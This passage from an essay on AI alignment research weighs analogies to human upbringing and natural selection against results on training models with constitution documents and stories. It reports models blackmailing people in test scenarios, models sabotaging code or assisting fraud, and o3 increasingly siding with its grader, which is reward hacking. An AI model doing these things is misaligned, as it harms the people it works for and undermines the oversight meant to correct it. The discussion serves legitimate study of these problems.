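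Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not test whether the values would last if training rewarded cheating. The researchers say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training encourages cheating.

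The weak effect of good examples is a problem for Sotala's comparison. Every example showed the desired behaviour, yet the trait the model acquired did not carry over well even to similar situations. The stronger effect of reasons has a parallel in a child's upbringing but not in natural selection, which cannot give reasons. This effect gives less support to the comparison with reward circuitry, because the models learned from written examples and documents instead of rewards.

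Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. None of the human comparisons fits this finding well. People may act differently in different roles, but their values do not usually depend so much on what they are called. The persona selection model explains the finding better, since a different name may evoke a different character.

Training on principles has not removed every problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. The idea of a character also may not remain a good guide. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* raises the possibility that longer and more intensive training after a model has learned from human writing will make it less like a character. Højmark and colleagues' results give some reason to take this seriously, because o3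 sided more with the grader as its training on rewards went on.
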